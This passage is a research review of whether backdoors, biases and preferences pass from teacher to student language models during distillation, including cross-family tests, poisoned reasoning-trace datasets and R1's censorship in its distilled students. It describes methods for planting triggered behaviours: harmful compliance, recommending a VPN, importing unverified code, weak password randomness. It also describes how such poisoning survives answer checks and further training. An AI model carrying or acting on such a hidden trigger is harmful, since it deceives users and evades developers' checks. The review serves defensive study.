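A developer who distils an open-weight teacher may start the student from a different model, perhaps one from another company. In most experiments with data unrelated to the trait being studied, though, teacher and student were copies of one base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences passed to such a student through number sequences, but hardly at all when a GPT model wrote the numbers and a Qwen model trained on them. If backdoors behaved the same way, choosing a student from another model family would be a simple protection.

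### A theorem for identical starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why shared weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step on a loss $L_T$. For the French backdoor, $L_T$ is low when the model answers prompts with a female name in French and all others in English. The step changes the teacher's weights by

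$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. Now take any distillation data, such as lists of numbers. If the step is small enough, the teacher's logits on those data change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each logit changes when each weight changes. The student trains to match the new logits. With a squared-error loss, its first step is

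$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is its learning rate. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, derive the step in this form. Its overlap with the teacher's step is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher. And since the teacher moved straight down the slope of $L_T$, the student's own value of that loss changes by about

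$$L_T(\theta_0 + \Delta_S) - L_T(\theta_0) \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student therefore gets slightly better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, by imitating the teacher on data unrelated to that task. The same conclusion holds for the KL loss, with a variance in place of the square.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Its score for answering Marie in French is $a + 2b$, and its score for some number is $3a - b$. The teacher trains on French and moves to $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$, which also raises its number score by 0.1. A student with the same design trains to raise its number score. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to $a = 0.03$, $b = -0.01$, and its French score rises by 0.01 even though it trained only on the number.

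Suppose the student is instead a different model, whose number score is $a - b$. Imitating the same rise of 0.1 moves its weights to $a = 0.01$, $b = -0.01$, and its French score falls by 0.01. The guarantee fails because the two models' number scores depend on their weights in different ways.

### What the theorem means for a backdoor

If teacher and student share a base model, the theorem implies that no choice of distillation data rules out inheritance in principle. But the student learns nothing if the backdoor does not change the teacher's logits on the distillation data, because $J\Delta_T$ and the student's step are then both zero. This agrees with the earlier proof about perfectly hidden backdoors.

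The theorem also does not guarantee that the student inherits the trigger along with the behaviour. The teacher's loss $L_T$ adds up errors on prompts with and without the trigger. A student that leaned slightly towards French on every prompt could lower the total if its loss fell more on prompts with female names than it rose on the others. It would then have inherited some of the behaviour without the trigger.

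The more serious limit is that the proof covers one small step, whereas real teachers and students take thousands. As the weights move, $J$ changes, and later steps need not line up with the teacher's original one. Zhang and Chen tested this on image classifiers, training the students only to match some extra outputs on random noise. The students improved as the teacher's weights moved further from the shared start, but beyond some point they got worse. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also assumes that the two models' weights stay close when it derives the effect.

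*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the alignment lasts over many training steps. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits, and the student was trained only to match three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, again on noise. The student reached 55% accuracy on digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78% of the time, though on average they were almost at right angles to it. When the researchers removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10% while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so a very weak alignment was enough when repeated over many steps.

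Another of Zhang and Chen's experiments comes closer to a backdoor. They trained a network on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained one copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained an unaltered copy, the student, to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In a very small network with four hidden units, the student confused the two items about 41% as often as the teacher. That percentage fell in wider networks and was about zero in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Identical starting weights are therefore not enough to pass the confusion to the student, possibly because the teacher's digit outputs contain too little information about what it learned about clothing.

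### What the student learns

The theorem does not establish which parts of the data carry a trait or what changes inside the student. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which are compatible with each other.

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in the data and identified "divergence tokens", the positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write most tokens in a number list identically, so only these positions distinguish them. According to Nief and colleagues, transfer disappeared when Schrodi's team left these tokens out of the student's loss. Schrodi's team also traced the effect to the model's early layers.

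If the same holds for backdoors, a French-backdoored teacher passes on its backdoor only at positions where it would write a different number from a clean copy. Dubiński and colleagues kept the half of their sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which probably raised the share of such positions. These divergence tokens may also explain why transfer weakens across families. When two numbers are almost equally likely, a small change to a model's weights can change which one it writes, but the same two numbers may not be almost equally likely in another model.

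Blank and colleagues describe the change in the student as learning a single steering vector. Adding the student's vector to the unmodified model made it express the teacher's preference, and undoing the shift along that vector in the student removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, a student was more likely to acquire a preference if the teacher's vector could produce it in the unmodified model. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the teacher's vector never produced the preference, and the students did not acquire it.

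One proposed explanation for why transfer fails across model families is that models represent the same concept in different directions. A test of this explanation used ten animal and emotion traits in a Qwen and an OLMo model. Steering a model with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting number lists it had written under that trait. Steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. When both models were versions of OLMo 3, the vector helped in every case. These results support the explanation only indirectly, because the test measured prediction and did not train students across families.

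Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector reproduces only part of what some students learn. For two skills, they optimised a vector on labelled examples and added it at one layer of the model. On the random-network task, the vector did as well as the student on familiar inputs, with each explaining about 39% of the variation. When every input was shifted by a half, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. The second skill was counting letters in a list of words. The unmodified model got 27.3% right, the model with the best vector got 48.8%, and a student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions got 59.8%. When the count was higher than any in the vector's training data, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the model with the vector was never right.

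They did not run this comparison on their backdoor. Their steered French teacher suggests that a fixed vector can produce a simple condition, but it is unclear whether it could produce a condition based on an arbitrary string.

### Why selected data can cross families

A third explanation deals with the choice of training examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an approximation that they call log-linearity. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

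$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

where $\psi$ turns the example into a vector, $\phi$ does the same for the system prompt, and the brackets stand for their inner product. Subtracting the case with no system prompt gives each example a score:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

A positive score means the example leans slightly towards the behaviour the system prompt describes, even if no reader could tell. These leanings largely cancel out in an ordinary dataset, but they add up if someone selects only high-scoring examples.

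Aden-Ali and colleagues applied this to preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. They told a teacher to respond in Spanish and used it to score a dataset that contained no Spanish. A student trained on the top-scoring pairs then responded in Spanish. They report that such effects also pass between model families. That makes sense if different models represent the same examples in roughly similar ways, so that an example that pushes one model towards Spanish also pushes another towards it.

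This matters for backdoors because a system prompt can also set a conditional rule, such as answering in French when the user gives a female name. An attacker could in principle score existing text for that rule, although the researchers tested only unconditional behaviours. Dubiński and colleagues used nearly the same score to select their number sequences.

Some new information can pass from teacher to student, at least between copies of one model when the student matches probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned part of a random network's behaviour, which no model could have had beforehand. This conflicts with an MIT lecture on the theory, which presents subliminal effects as amplifying tendencies the model already has rather than sending it new information. If the lecture were right, a meaningless trigger such as "tq" would be less of a concern, because a clean model has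 no relevant tendency to amplify.

### The claim that only LoRA students are affected

The results of Feng and colleagues count against Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact. So does *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), in which Tang, Anand and Paulo transferred an animal preference in a model with 160 million weights, using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. If Nief and colleagues' conclusion were right, the base model would be a minor issue, because a developer could avoid the effect by training all the weights.

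LoRA may still matter because it limits how far the student moves. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that kept a rank-256 student's changes small, and the student then acquired the cat preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without the penalty. They think this is because constrained training favours simpler solutions. The same result would be expected if the theorem's mechanism works best near the shared starting weights.

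### Results across model families

The published tests across families differ so much in what the student trained on that their headline numbers are hard to compare.

| Experiment | Teacher and student | Training signal | Behaviour | Student's rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT to Qwen | Numbers, as text | Animal preference | Near zero | – |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen3.6 to Nemotron 3 | Ordinary answers, as text | Counting letters correctly | 9.5% | 9.3% with a clean teacher |
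| De Muri and colleagues | Llama 2 to Mistral | Probabilities | French answers | 68.6% | 3.3% without the trigger |
| De Muri and colleagues | Llama 2 to Mistral | Probabilities | Harmful compliance | 20.7% | 21.1% without the trigger |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 to Qwen3 | Filtered answers, as text | Favouring Reagan | 96% | 0% with clean data |
| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Filtered answers, as text | Favouring Reagan | 6% | 0% with clean data |

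Training the Nemotron student directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it did not fail because the task was too hard. A student that shared the teacher's base model had learned a good deal from the same kind of data. This is the clearest negative result, though it concerns a skill rather than a backdoor and covers only one pair of models.

The two results most relevant to backdoors come from De Muri and colleagues, who used the same pair of models in both. The difference between model families therefore cannot by itself explain why one backdoor passed to the student and the other did not. The same type of trigger did pass harmful compliance from one Llama 2 model to another. The Mistral student still refused almost four fifths of harmful requests, so there was plenty of room for the trigger to increase compliance.

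The strength of Draganov and colleagues' attack does not depend only on how closely the models are related. Gemma 4 acquired the preference for Reagan least, but it acquired the Catholic preference at 38%, about as much as Llama 3.1 (40%) and more than Qwen3 (12%). The researchers could not predict which combinations would work best.

### Numbers that crossed families anyway

Tang and colleagues varied what teacher and student had in common more carefully than anyone else. They used small models, mostly Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with 1 billion, whose developers had released versions that differ in one respect at a time. Students trained on number sequences written by teachers that preferred a particular animal. Many settings produced little or no transfer, so the researchers measured the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student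 did. The table shows this share and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
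| OLMo: neither starting weights nor training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo: different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition at rates far above chance, so a shared base model is not necessary, even for transfer through numbers. But transfer was much weaker without one. Some of the strongest results across Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer of preferences through numbers between different base models.

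These results conflict with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which describes the student as initially identical to the teacher and the signal as meaningless connections that the two share. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also argue that the starting weights need not match closely. In their digit classifiers, transfer still occurred with random hidden layers, and even with a change of design, as long as the two models had compatible output heads, the parts that turn a network's internal values into scores.

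Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can depend on which model is the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the smallest Pythia model passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little of that preference from any of them. Failed transfer between one pair of models, such as Qwen and Nemotron, is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

### Two kinds of signal

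Most of these results make sense if a teacher's outputs can carry two kinds of signal. The first consists of arbitrary side effects of the teacher's particular weights, such as a preference for one number over another. A student that starts from the same weights can learn from this signal, as in the toy model, but a student with different weights mostly cannot. The second kind has the same meaning for any model, and may be a choice of words that suggests Catholicism or a higher probability for French words. A student that learns to match a higher probability for "Le" becomes more likely to write French, whatever its weights are.

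The French backdoor reached Mistral because the student matched the teacher's probabilities, which directly showed its preference for French. Harmful compliance leaves little visible trace in answers to harmless instructions, so whatever passed from one Llama 2 to another may have been mostly side effects of their shared weights. The letter-counting teacher's answers to ordinary instructions also had no visible connection to counting. In Draganov and colleagues' data, faint religious or political wording survived the filters. When they had another model rewrite every answer, the share of GPT-4.1's replies that named Catholicism fell only from 64% to 44%. Rewriting would probably have destroyed a signal that depended on the teacher's exact tokens.

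The best direct test is another of Tang and colleagues' experiments. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student matched the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and removed the names of ten animals from the loss. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, the preference for bears weakened sharply but did not vanish. Almost none of it passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to one with 410 million weights. The two-signal account predicts this result, since removing the visible signal should leave only the one that depends on shared weights. However, the experiment tested only one preference in very small models, and tokens related to bears may have remained in the loss.

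Some evidence fits less well. De Muri and colleagues' harmful backdoor passed from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, so the two models could not have had identical weights. Related models from one developer may be similar enough for the first kind of signal to pass partly between them. The transfer of numbers from Pythia to OLMo also suggests that the boundary is not sharp. Models trained on similar text may learn some of the same associations between numbers and words, so a preference for certain numbers may not be entirely arbitrary.

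Refusals are visible in a teacher's probabilities, and all four of Mansurov and colleagues' refusal triggers passed to some extent to students smaller than the teacher. But for each trigger, the student the same size as the teacher inherited more of the backdoor. Shared weights may explain the difference, but the smaller models may also have been worse at learning the backdoor.

### A test for backdoors

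The evidence for two signals comes mainly from studies of preferences. The closest thing to a test of a condition in text is Draganov and colleagues' experiment linking Reagan to Catholicism. The link passed from Gemma 3, which generated the data, to GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2, but no teacher had a backdoor.

A better experiment would distil each of Dubiński and colleagues' French teachers into a clean copy of its base model and into students from other families. Two versions of each student would train on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary English answers, one with the full loss and one with typically French tokens removed from it. Where teacher and student have different vocabularies, the researchers could use only the shared tokens, as Tang and colleagues did. Students of clean teachers would serve as controls, and the margin gap between female and male names would measure partial inheritance.

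If the account is right, every student should acquire some of the backdoor when trained on the complete probabilities. When the French tokens are removed, only the student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model should still acquire much of it. If a student from another family learned the backdoor equally well without those tokens, that would show that backdoors can pass between families in some other way. Repeating the experiment with harmful compliance as the backdoor behaviour would show whether the Mistral result reflects a general barrier between families or only an unfavourable pair of models.

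## How closely the experiments match distillation from open-weight reasoning models

Most of the students in these experiments trained on short answers, and many were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Developers who distil from open-weight reasoning models usually have the teacher write long worked solutions, then fine-tune a student on the text. None of the experiments described so far used a backdoored teacher this way. The closest evidence comes from tests with altered reasoning traces and from a real teacher, DeepSeek's R1, that avoids certain political topics.

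### Who distils from whom

DeepSeek introduced R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released six smaller "student" models that it had fine-tuned on R1's output. The company's model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 bf16* page, lists R1 at 671 billion weights and the students at 1.5 to 70 billion. Four students started as Qwen2.5 models and two as Llama 3 models. NVIDIA's card for one of the Qwen students lists 800,000 training samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the students did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so other developers have a good reason to copy the method.

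Many people use these students. A Hugging Face listing from about March 2025 showed 1.62 million downloads of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

Other teachers soon followed. Mansurov and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also used distillation to improve their smaller models. *Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025) trained models on traces from R1 or from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* (ICLR 2026) used R1, GPT-OSS and the Qwen team's QwQ as teachers for Qwen students. Hobbyists distill models too, and Hessling tested one that learned from DeepSeek V4 Flash in *What does the DeepSeek-V4 distill actually add to a 9B Qwen?* The distilled model finished five long agent tasks within its reasoning limit, while the Qwen model it started from hit the limit on three.

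Companies sometimes build on an open model's weights instead of distilling from it. The coding company Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Any backdoor in Kimi 2.5 would have been in Composer 2 from the start, so the evidence on distillation does not apply to this case.

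A developer does not need to run a teacher, because several collections of reasoning traces are public. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists some popular ones on Hugging Face.

| Dataset | Publisher | Examples | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Open Thoughts | 228,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | Open R1 | 450,000 | 14,000 |
| OpenMathReasoning | NVIDIA | 5.7 million | 12,000 |
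| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | Bespoke | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | FreedomAI | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| s1K | Simple Scaling | 1,000 | 2,000 |

(Two of the sizes are about double the number in the dataset's name, perhaps because the listing counts two versions of each example.) Anyone can copy such a dataset, change a few traces and upload it again. A student trained on the altered copy could acquire a backdoor that its teacher never had.

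### Where practice departs from the experiments

The table lists the main differences and their likely effect on whether a student inherits a hidden trigger from its teacher.

| Common practice | Likely effect on the risk | Tested with a backdoored teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of thousands of tokens | Raises it | No |
| Training on text, not probabilities | Lowers it | Yes, with short answers |
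| Student from another model family | Lowers it for signals that depend on shared weights | In a few pairs |
| Traces from several teachers | Lowers it | No |
| Keeping only traces with correct answers | Lowers it if the behaviour spoils the answer | No |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | Unclear | No |

The length of reasoning traces is the difference most likely to raise the risk. If R1's 800,000 samples averaged 4,000 tokens, a student would train on 3.2 billion tokens of R1's text, about 300 times as many as in 52,000 Alpaca answers of 200 tokens. More text gives the teacher more chances to write the unlikely tokens that carry a faint signal. A long trace also covers more words and subjects than a short answer, so the teacher may write part of its own trigger and react to it. However, much of this text is mathematics, and De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor barely passed through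 mathematical text.

Mixing data from several teachers should weaken a faint signal from one of them, because the signal's effect seems to depend on its share of the data. It should do less to weaken explicit examples of a trigger setting off the backdoor, because their effect depends more on how many there are. Ten triggered traces from one compromised teacher might therefore still do harm in a large mixture.

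A filter for correct answers catches only some behaviours. It would delete a refusal to solve an equation, but it might keep a solution in French, because the final answer is right. It also does not check the reasoning trace, which is most of what the student learns from.

Backdoors outlast other training on clean text, so later reinforcement learning may do little to remove them. It could, however, weaken a behaviour that interfered with correct answers.

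### Altered traces with correct answers

*Thought-Transfer* tests an attack in which someone republishes a trace dataset after rewriting a few of the traces, without changing any question or correct final answer. In the main experiments, the researchers altered 10 organic chemistry traces among the 1,000 in s1K. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the whole set for three passes, then asked it 100 questions on a subject absent from the training questions. In the code experiment, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming traces.

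| Planted behaviour | Subject of the test questions | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictional textbook | Chemistry study materials | 79.0 |
| Define aromatic molecules too narrowly | Chemistry concepts | 43.0 |
| Recommend a particular VPN | Online privacy | 69.0 |
| Overstate the anonymity a VPN gives | Online privacy | 22.0 |
| Import an unverified code library | Web scraping | 98.0 |

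The subject of the question works as the trigger here. In the two chemistry tests, the model never showed the behaviour on other subjects or after training on clean traces.

The altered chemistry traces discussed the VPN openly, so the student saw examples of the recommendation. The chemistry and privacy tasks, which the researchers call unrelated, were therefore unrelated only in their questions. This makes the experiment much closer to ordinary poisoning than to subliminal learning through numbers. The more troubling results are that so few examples were enough and that checking the answers would not have found them.

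A developer would also have had a reason to keep the poisoned model. In the VPN experiment, it scored 88.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 51.0% on GPQA, up from 78.0% and 39.4% before any reasoning training, so the gains presumably come from the 990 clean traces.

Further training did little to remove the behaviour. After three more passes on an equal amount of clean data, the success rate of a 14-billion-weight model went from 81% to 80%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, cut the rate in a 3-billion-weight model from 60% to 51% after two passes over 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. The model's score on the mathematics problems also fell from 63.8% to 51.2%, so the training removed useful reasoning along with the planted behaviour. Neither test used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

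### Why the trace does not always reach the answer

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, also poisoned only the traces and had much less success. They tried to make a Qwen model with 32 billion weights solve the wrong problem when given certain questions. Their altered traces began on one problem, treated it as equivalent to another and solved that one instead, while the final answer still addressed the original question. When poisoned examples made up about 17% of the training data, the highest share tested, 63.75% of the test traces ended on a wrong problem, but only 14% of the final answers did.

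The researchers give two reasons. In 17 of 680 cases, the model identified the mismatch and argued about it in its trace. Far more often, it finished the wrong problem in its trace but did not use the result in its answer. After the special token that separates the trace from the answer, the model returned to the original question. It had learned to do this from its training examples, where every poisoned trace was followed by a clean answer. When the researchers also poisoned the answers for one problem, the model gave poisoned answers to 84% of the test questions on that problem.

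*Thought-Transfer* also kept its training answers clean, so clean answers alone cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is that a textbook recommendation fits easily into a correct answer, whereas solving the wrong problem contradicts the question. The lower rates for false ideas about molecules and VPNs support this explanation, because those ideas conflicted with what the model had already learned. Another possible reason is that Foerster and colleagues tested the model on the kinds of question for which it had been trained to ignore its trace, while the privacy questions were new to the *Thought-Transfer* model.

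If this is right, a planted behaviour that adds something to an answer is more likely to pass through reasoning traces than one that makes the answer wrong. De Muri and colleagues' switch to French and Mansurov and colleagues' refusals fall between these two kinds, and no one appears to have tested either with reasoning traces.

### A bias that grows in the student

Neither experiment used a backdoored teacher. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, although their teacher produced ordinary answers instead of long reasoning traces. Their attacker can only add a few examples to the teacher's training data and cannot alter the student or its training data. In the main test, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples were product-review summaries that advertised a fictional shop. The teacher, a Gemma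 2 model with 9 billion weights, then answered 5,000 prompts from ten tasks, including review summarisation, and the researchers trained a Gemma 2 student with 2 billion weights on its answers.

The teacher advertised the shop in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks. The difference is smaller than the spread between the three runs, so it proves little on its own. But the student also advertised more than its teacher in every other reported pairing, including pairings across model families. For example, the rate rose from 55.6% in a Gemma 2 teacher to 74.6% in its Qwen2 student.

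The growth is much clearer when the attacker spreads 50 biased examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the shop in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. This may be because the student trained on far more biased examples. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples were biased, but the teacher then biased about 69% of its answers on the distillation tasks, so roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training examples contained an advertisement.

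The same thing happened with subtler behaviours. When the researchers trained a teacher to write password code with weak random numbers, it did so in 75.8% of cases and its student did so in 88.5%. They used a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student in this test and trained all the weights, so neither LoRA nor a shared base model can explain the result. In the advertising tests, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text raised the student's rate by at most 4 percentage points.

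Text distillation transfers a backdoor poorly when its trigger never appears in the data, but it transfers these biases very well because they appear openly in the teacher's answers. The trigger was a common task, which the developer's prompts included. An attacker who chose a topic as the trigger would therefore not need De Muri and colleagues' composite words, as long as developers distil on that topic. However, the developer can read the biased answers. Advertisements for an unknown shop are easy to spot, but weak random numbers are much harder to notice.

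### Whether anyone has found a planted trigger

There is no publicly known case of a planted trigger in a widely used open-weight model. Semafor reports that American officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models that could send out users' information, but that no solid evidence has established this. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor is hard to find without its trigger. The natural cases below therefore concern behaviours that developers trained on purpose or produced by accident, not attacks on distillation.

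Nobody designed these behaviours to survive distillation. If they fail to pass to students, a trigger built for that purpose might still succeed.

### R1's political refusals in its students

R1's handling of Chinese politics is the best natural test. It resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, except that it is not hidden. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its reasoning on all of them, giving a set answer in praise of China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest. The uniform wording suggests deliberate training, and the researchers think design choices are the likely cause.

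They then put the same prompts to DeepSeek's six distilled students.

| Student | Censored answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 0.26 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.30 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.25 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.15 |

A rate of 0.30% is about 30 of the 10,030 prompts. Most of the censored answers concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and in most of them the student wrote some reasoning before refusing. The researchers suggest that the distillation data may have included a few censored answers.

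This is the strongest evidence from practice that a conditional behaviour can fail to pass from teacher to student. The teacher showed it on all these prompts, the students were real products and the training set was large. But the students started from other model families and trained on text, so we cannot separate the effect of the topic's absence from the effects of family and method. The test also checked only for refusals and set answers, so it would have missed a student that reasoned normally and reached a slanted conclusion. It was run only in English, and R1 itself censored 99.6% of the same prompts in Chinese.

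The researchers then showed that a few censored answers could change the outcome. They added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 traces of s1K and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights for five passes over the combined data. With 10 added answers, the model gave censored answers to 82.0% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 the rate was 95.5%. When the 10 added answers were all the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%. The model's mathematics and science scores barely fell.

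Students trained on more censored examples also censored other Chinese political topics, and they more often answered ordinary science questions without any reasoning. They had learned part of R1's behaviour but applied it to too wide a range of questions.

DeepSeek's students were trained on 800,000 samples, and it is unclear whether 30 would be enough in a set that large. Still, the contrast between 0.3% and 95.5% suggests that the content of the prompts matters more than distilling from a censored teacher.

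### DeepSeek V4 Flash and a finance model

The AI company CTGT reported a similar result in July 2026. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether the student had picked up the teacher's political habits. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, wrote in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News that the distilled model behaved the same as its American base.

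Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article from a security company, gives the design and the figures. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about a sensitive Chinese subject and one similar question about something else. AI judges scored how fully each answer engaged with the facts, from 0 to 100. Subtracting the average from 100 gives an avoidance score $A$, and the measure of interest is

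$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{sensitive}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

The gap was 45.45 points for the teacher. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.43 points before training and −1.39 afterwards. A version that learned from its own hints had a gap of 0.26 points.

The student had very little chance to inherit anything from the teacher, though. When it made a mistake on a problem, the teacher wrote a short hint at the point of the error, and the student continued from there in its own words. The loss covered only about 100 tokens of that continuation. The training data had 176 such examples and 181 supervised completions, all about finance. Developers who train on hundreds of thousands of complete traces expose their students to far more of the teacher's text.

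The result is therefore good evidence that a few hundred finance hints do not transfer political censorship to a model from another family, but weak evidence about distilling from DeepSeek in general. Semafor also points out that CTGT tested only one pair of models. The company makes custom models for financial firms, which have an interest in hearing that such methods are safe.

Comparing the student with its own base model was the right choice, because models with no Chinese teacher can also treat political subjects unevenly. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies, five of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. A student that avoids criticising one government may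 have learned this from its teacher or from its own earlier training.

### Names that passed by accident

Some traits pass to students unintentionally. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a test on OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights. The model called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on human-written answers, and in 52.8% and 54.0% after training on answers from two of Anthropic's Claude models. The student came from a different model family than the teachers and trained only on text.

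But the same test found little transfer from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5. Before training on the teacher's answers, the OLMo model already called itself Claude 4.0% of the time, so the answers may have strengthened an association it had picked up from the web. A name or a favourite animal should also be easier to inherit than a trigger. Still, the test shows that two teachers used in the same way can affect the same student very differently, so finding no transfer from one open-weight teacher is weak evidence about another.

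## How an inherited trigger can be found or kept out

Inheritance varies widely between teacher-student pairs, so developers who distil from an untrusted teacher have to check their own student. They can also lower the risk beforehand. Both steps depend on measuring inheritance correctly, which is easy to get wrong.

### Measuring inheritance

The students that Mansurov and colleagues trained paraphrased the planted sentence, so exact matching gave every student a score of 0.0%. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, found refusal rates of up to 85.5%. Some students wrote that they could not help with the request, and others treated a harmless task, such as predicting sales, as a forbidden one. Searching for shorter phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and counted some answers that were not refusals.

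A judge can also be wrong. The judge's rate differed from the exact-match rate by at most one percentage point on the teachers, which repeat the planted sentence almost exactly. The judge also agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 randomly chosen answers. Neither check is much evidence of how well the judge recognises paraphrased refusals, because the teachers' refusals are easy to recognise and most of the 50 answers were probably not refusals.

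A sound test also needs controls. The tester should give the student the same prompts with and without the trigger, then do the same with a student distilled in the same way from a clean teacher. The part of the effect that comes from the teacher's backdoor is

$$E = (\text{ASR} - \text{FTR})_{\text{student of backdoored teacher}} - (\text{ASR} - \text{FTR})_{\text{student of clean teacher}}$$

The first bracket removes general changes, such as a loss of refusals. The second removes effects the trigger would have on any model, such as confusion from stray words.

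Mansurov's team used clean teachers as controls when testing scientific knowledge, but when testing backdoors they instead compared each student with the same model before distillation. The lack of a clean-teacher control hardly matters for their strongest result, because that student refused 85.5% of prompts with the composite trigger and 4.0% without it, while the undistilled model refused 1.5% with or without the trigger. It matters more for the smallest Qwen student, which refused 11.0% of prompts with "BadMagic" and 4.0% without it.

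Testers need several training runs, because identical runs can produce very different rates of the backdoor behaviour. They also need to try strings that resemble the trigger, to check that the student has learned the trigger itself. If a student shows the behaviour on none of $n$ triggered prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), or 1.5% for 200 prompts.

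A test can also fail because the trigger is deleted before the model reads it. Software that runs language models often shortens long inputs, which can remove the trigger. In *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, when the software cut text from the end of the input, triggers in the system prompt, near the front, survived most often, 97% of the time. A tester who does not confirm that the trigger reached the model may record a working backdoor as a failed one.

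### Choosing the teacher and the training signal

These controls require the tester to know the trigger, as researchers who planted it do. A developer who has downloaded a teacher model usually does not know it and has to choose among precautions that work without it.

| Precaution | Cost in capability | Tested with a backdoored teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on text, not probabilities | None on average in one comparison | Yes |
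| Use a teacher from another model family | Not measured | In a few pairs |
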